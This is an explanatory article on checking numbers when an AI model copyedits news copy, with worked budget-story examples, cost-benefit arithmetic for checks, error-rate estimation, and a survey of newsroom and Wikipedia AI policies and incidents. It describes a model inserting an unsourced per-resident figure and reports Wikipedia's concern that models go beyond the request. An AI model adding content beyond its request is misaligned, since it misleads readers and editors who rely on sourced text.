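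Converting a figure back to its original currency catches arithmetic slips. At €1.15 to the pound, €55.9m converts back to £48.6m. This check can't show that 1.15 was the right rate for that date, so the editor has to look up the rate separately.

The rule is stricter for figures inside quotation marks, which the model shouldn't change even to make them more precise. If a councillor said "nearly eight per cent", that shouldn't become 7.6%. Any correction belongs outside the quotation.

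### Four edits to the budget story

Suppose the draft has the budget rising 7.6% to £52.3m and the largest department's share rising "2%". The model proposes four changes.

The model suggests replacing "7.6%" with "almost 8%". The new wording is accurate, but it is less precise and has no advantage in the body of the story. A reader who adds 8% to last year's £48.6m gets £52.5m, which doesn't match the total in the same sentence. If a table further down still has 7.6%, the story would also give two values for the same rise. The editor should reject the change here, though "almost 8%" would be fine in a headline.

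The next edit changes "2%" to "2 percentage points". The shares are 38.9% and 40.9%, a difference of 2.0 points, so the editor should accept the edit. The original was wrong because the share rose by about 5% in relative terms. If the model had proposed the opposite change, from points to percent, the same subtraction would be enough to reject it.

The model also changes the total from £52.3m to £52.2m. The editor can reject this edit just by adding the tenths digits of the four allocations, which come to 23, so the total must end in 3. Accepting the edit would also have made the growth rate wrong, because a total of £52.2m implies a rise of 7.4%.

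Even if the four allocations had added up to £52.2m, the printed total could still have been right. Rounding may put each allocation off by up to £0.05m, and the sum of all four by up to £0.2m, so a gap of £0.1m or £0.2m doesn't prove an error. The editor would have to ask the council.

Finally, the model adds that the budget comes to "£209 for each resident". The council's document doesn't give a population, so the figure has no source. The editor can work out what the model must have assumed:

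£52,300,000 ÷ £209 ≈ 250,000 residents

If the official estimate is 230,000, the right answer is £227. The US public broadcaster PBS requires its producers to be able to "identify the source for each asserted fact", and this figure doesn't meet that requirement, so the editor should reject it. If the writer likes the idea, the figure can be restored once someone has found a population estimate, noted its date and redone the division.

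### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything with equal care. A check is worth doing if

chance of an error × cost of publishing the error > cost of the check

Suppose dealing with a published error takes 300 minutes of staff time, including finding out what happened, correcting the story and answering complaints. Checking a figure takes half a minute. If 0.2% of figures are wrong, skipping the check adds an average of 0.002 × 300 = 0.6 minutes of later work per figure, so the check is worth doing. If only 0.05% are wrong, skipping it adds 0.15 minutes, which is less than the check takes, so the editor's time is better spent elsewhere.

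The break-even error rate is the cost of the check divided by the cost of the error. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Check | Time per figure | Worth doing if the error rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| Glance at the result of a number comparison | 5 seconds | 0.03% |
| Look the figure up in the source | 30 seconds | 0.17% |
| Find both operands and redo a percentage | 2 minutes | 0.7% |
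| Phone the council | 15 minutes | 5% |

Running a program that compares the figures before and after an edit takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even with a very reliable model. Phoning someone to check a figure takes more effort, so it makes sense only when the figure already looks doubtful.

The rule assumes that the check always finds the error. If it finds only 80% of errors, the expected time saved at an error rate of 0.2% falls from 0.6 to 0.48 minutes, slightly less than the half-minute the check takes. Because such a small change can reverse whether the check is worthwhile, the break-even point is only a rough guide.

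The damage from an error varies much more than the time a check takes. IPSO's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* explains that the UK press code requires publishers to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. Such a correction brings some public embarrassment, and the error may also harm readers, which staff time doesn't measure. For a drug dose or a company's profit forecast, the equivalent of 3,000 minutes of staff time might be a better guess at the damage, and the half-minute check would then be worth doing at an error rate of 0.017%. An error in the number of chairs in the council chamber may do so little damage that the check is never worth doing.

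Rejecting an edit means giving up whatever improvement it would have made. For "almost 8%" that is almost nothing, so rejecting the edit is better than checking it or taking the risk. Rejecting "2 percentage points" would mean publishing an error, because the original was wrong. A blanket ban on numerical edits is therefore less cautious than it appears.

### Measuring error rates on local texts

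The cost rule needs an error rate, and published tests are a poor source for one. They mostly use older models and harder tasks than copyediting. Results can also change greatly with the kind of text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, did far better on random keys than on contract clauses. Under the rule, an error rate of 0.05% leads to the opposite decision from a rate of 0.2%, and a newsroom can't learn from any benchmark which of the two applies to its own model, instructions and documents.

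A newsroom can measure the rate itself by giving the model texts whose figures it has already verified and counting how many come back wrong. A good model may make no errors at all in a short trial, but this doesn't mean that its error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct figures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

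(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 300, this gives p = 0.99%. So if 300 figures contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. p is approximately 3 ÷ n.

An upper bound of 1% on the error rate is too high to justify dropping the half-minute check, which breaks even at an error rate of 0.17%. Showing that the rate is below 0.17% would take about 1,800 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 0.05% would take about 6,000. With one error in 300 trials, the upper bound is about 1.6%.

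For reworded text, a program can check all 1,800 trials by comparing the figures, and nine budget reports with 200 figures each would supply enough. Derived figures take longer because someone has to recalculate them. At two minutes each, 1,800 would take 60 hours. Most newsrooms will never show that a model's percentages are reliable enough to print unchecked, so they should keep recalculating them.

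Errors tend to cluster within a document, so figures from the same document aren't independent trials, and it helps to count documents as well as figures. By the same formula, nine reports without errors are compatible with errors in as many as 28% of reports. A trial with many short documents is more informative than one with a few long ones, because much of the damage in repeated editing comes from rare, large failures.

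The count is also only as reliable as the person or program doing the comparison. If a checker misses 30% of errors, 300 apparently clean figures provide only as much evidence as 210 checked perfectly, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to 1.4%.

The easiest way to collect this data is to log each of the model's edits with its type, the figure before and after, and whether the edit was right. Each type needs its own count, because hundreds of correctly copied figures are no evidence that the model gets conversions right. The counts should restart when the newsroom changes its model or its standard instructions.

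### What newsrooms and Wikipedia allow

Newsroom policies on AI rarely go into this much detail. CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, found three peer-reviewed papers that together cover 97 such policies. It concludes that few of the policies state their priorities in concrete terms or include clear oversight mechanisms. Some call for "proper" or "appropriate" use without defining either word.

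The German news agency dpa encourages its staff to use AI, but only in a supporting role. Under its directive (dpa, 2026), a journalist must write and verify the original story, then check the facts again in any version that AI derives from it, such as a summary or an audio script. The agency says that AI tools are currently "not suitable for the final verification of facts", but that some can make assessing information easier and faster.

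The Associated Press has a similar policy. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), AP journalists may use AI to help with tasks such as grammar, spelling, headlines and summaries. It can't replace fact-checking or source verification, and a journalist must review everything it produces.

The technology site Ars Technica allows AI tools for grammar checks, style suggestions and feedback on structure, but the tools "can recommend changes; only humans can make them". This rule is useful for numbers because an editor who makes each change by hand has to look at it, and the model can't alter anything else on the page. The editor can still approve a wrong recommendation.

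In March 2026, Wikipedia adopted a guideline that prohibits editors from using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. The previous guideline had only banned generating whole new articles. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some of them after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own. According to the guideline, models can go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. Adair reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming.

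Wikipedia's rule prohibits the figure per resident because it is new content. The rule is less clear about the "corrected" total, which an editor could see as either a refinement or new content. Either way, the editor would still have to add up the departments' figures to check it.

Other publishers' policies differ more. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* (2026) rules out publishing stories drafted or edited with AI tools, so a model could not make any of the four budget edits there. The New York Times forbids freelancers to use AI to "clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their work, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026), but has separate guidelines and approved tools for its staff. By contrast, FāVS News' *AI Policy* lists tightening language and fact-checking among the site's uses of AI.

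The disagreement over copyediting is partly about authorship and readers' trust, which error rates can't settle. On fact-checking, dpa and AP seem right. A model can suggest which figures to check, but its verdict shouldn't be final, given the precision and recall measured so far. The dpa, Ars Technica and Wikipedia rules all require human review but don't specify a separate check for figures, so an editor who follows them still needs a procedure for checking figures.

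### Published mistakes that involved figures

The trade magazine Press Gazette keeps a running list of AI mistakes in journalism (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). Most of the cases involve fake authors, invented quotations or undisclosed use of AI, and only one entry mentions wrong numbers.

The technology site CNET used an in-house AI system to draft 77 short explainers about personal finance, starting in November 2022. After critics found factual errors in one, the editors audited all 77 and issued corrections on 41 (53%). The editor-in-chief wrote that a small number needed substantial correction, while several others had minor problems such as incomplete company names, vague language or "transposed numbers".

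CNET's editors had written the outlines and had added to and edited every draft before publication, but they still missed the transposed numbers. That is what one would expect if they read the drafts for sense and didn't compare each figure with a source. The case also supports a high estimate of the work an error can cause, since one faulty story led to an audit of 76 others. It is much weaker evidence about current models because CNET's system is four years old. Tobitt doesn't break down the 41 corrections, so the share that involved figures is unknown.

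In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken published a fact box with false claims about an author's books and prizes. Staff had a tool that builds fact boxes from the newspaper's own archive, but someone used an open AI tool instead. Nobody checked the result, although the newspaper's procedures required a person to check and approve it. Such a rule is of little use if staff can publish a page without recording that someone checked it.

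Two other cases involved editing with AI, though no one reported a wrong figure in either. The Australian site Crikey removed four articles in March 2026 after their author confirmed using ChatGPT to proofread, check spelling and suggest better phrasing. In August, the Financial Times added a note to a column on US tariffs because its author had used AI to condense a longer draft. Both publications acted because the authors had broken their rules. But condensing is one of the riskier edits for a text full of numbers, because the model has to select which figures to drop and which to round.

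The list can't show how often AI puts wrong figures into print. Invented quotations make news because the person quoted can object, but there is usually no one to complain about a transposed digit. If a reader does spot one, the correction may not mention AI.

### Whether people notice a model's wrong figures

Almost every rule above depends on a person noticing the mistake, but there is little direct evidence on how often people notice wrong figures in a model's text. Most reported cases involve other kinds of error.

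Columbia Journalism Review describes a case at the US newspaper chain McClatchy, where journalists had reviewed an AI-written article and confirmed that it was factual. The article still contained a mistake, which the company said was about which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The magazine suggests that the system may have created new work, because writers now have to check machine-written copy against their notes for errors they would never have made themselves.

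People can miss errors far more obvious than a changed digit. In July 2026, Marie Claire Australia published an article containing a paragraph of chatbot output that compared two ways of phrasing a sentence. The publisher confirmed that a reporter had used AI to refine the wording. An editor who misses a paragraph like that will probably also miss a change from £48.6m to £46.8m.

Editors are also more likely to miss a mistake when they are tired. Media Helping Media reports on a study of newsrooms in which checking AI text line by line added to the workload of senior editors and copy editors, who were often already busy. This is another reason to have a program do the mechanical comparison and save the editor's attention for the words around each figure.

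None of this shows that people are worse at checking AI text than at checking each other's. CNET's 53% has no comparison group, because the site didn't audit 77 stories written by people in the same way. People also miss numerical errors in human work, such as the inconsistent p-values that statcheck found in peer-reviewed papers. According to Full Fact's *How we use AI in our editorial work*, at least two senior staff review every fact check in addition to the writer, presumably because one reader isn't enough.

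This is the best argument for using models more widely as checkers. In the manuscript with 200 figures, 4 of them wrong, an editor who works alone and finds 70% of the errors leaves 1.2 in the text on average. Suppose a model also checks the manuscript, and that it too finds 70% of the errors but wrongly flags 3% of the correct figures.

| Who checks | Errors left | Correction time saved |
|---|---|---|
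| Editor alone | 1.2 | |
| Editor and model, independent misses | 0.4 | 252 minutes |
| Editor and model, misses with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.8 | 126 minutes |
| Model alone, editor only reviews its flags | 1.2 | none |

Each published error avoided counts as 300 minutes in the last column. The model raises about nine flags, which take the editor four to five minutes to review at half a minute each. The extra pass is easily worth the time, even if the model often misses the same errors as the editor. These figures also depend on the editor judging every flag correctly rather than accepting them all.

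The benefit disappears if the editor stops checking, because the model alone leaves 1.2 errors, the same number as before. The editor may still believe that the text has been checked twice. If a clean report from the model makes the editor less careful, so that the editor finds 35% of errors instead of 70%, half of the best-case benefit is lost.

An editor can guard against this by reading the text before looking at the model's flags. A newsroom could also occasionally plant a few wrong figures in practice copy, as researchers do to test models, to find out how many its editors catch.
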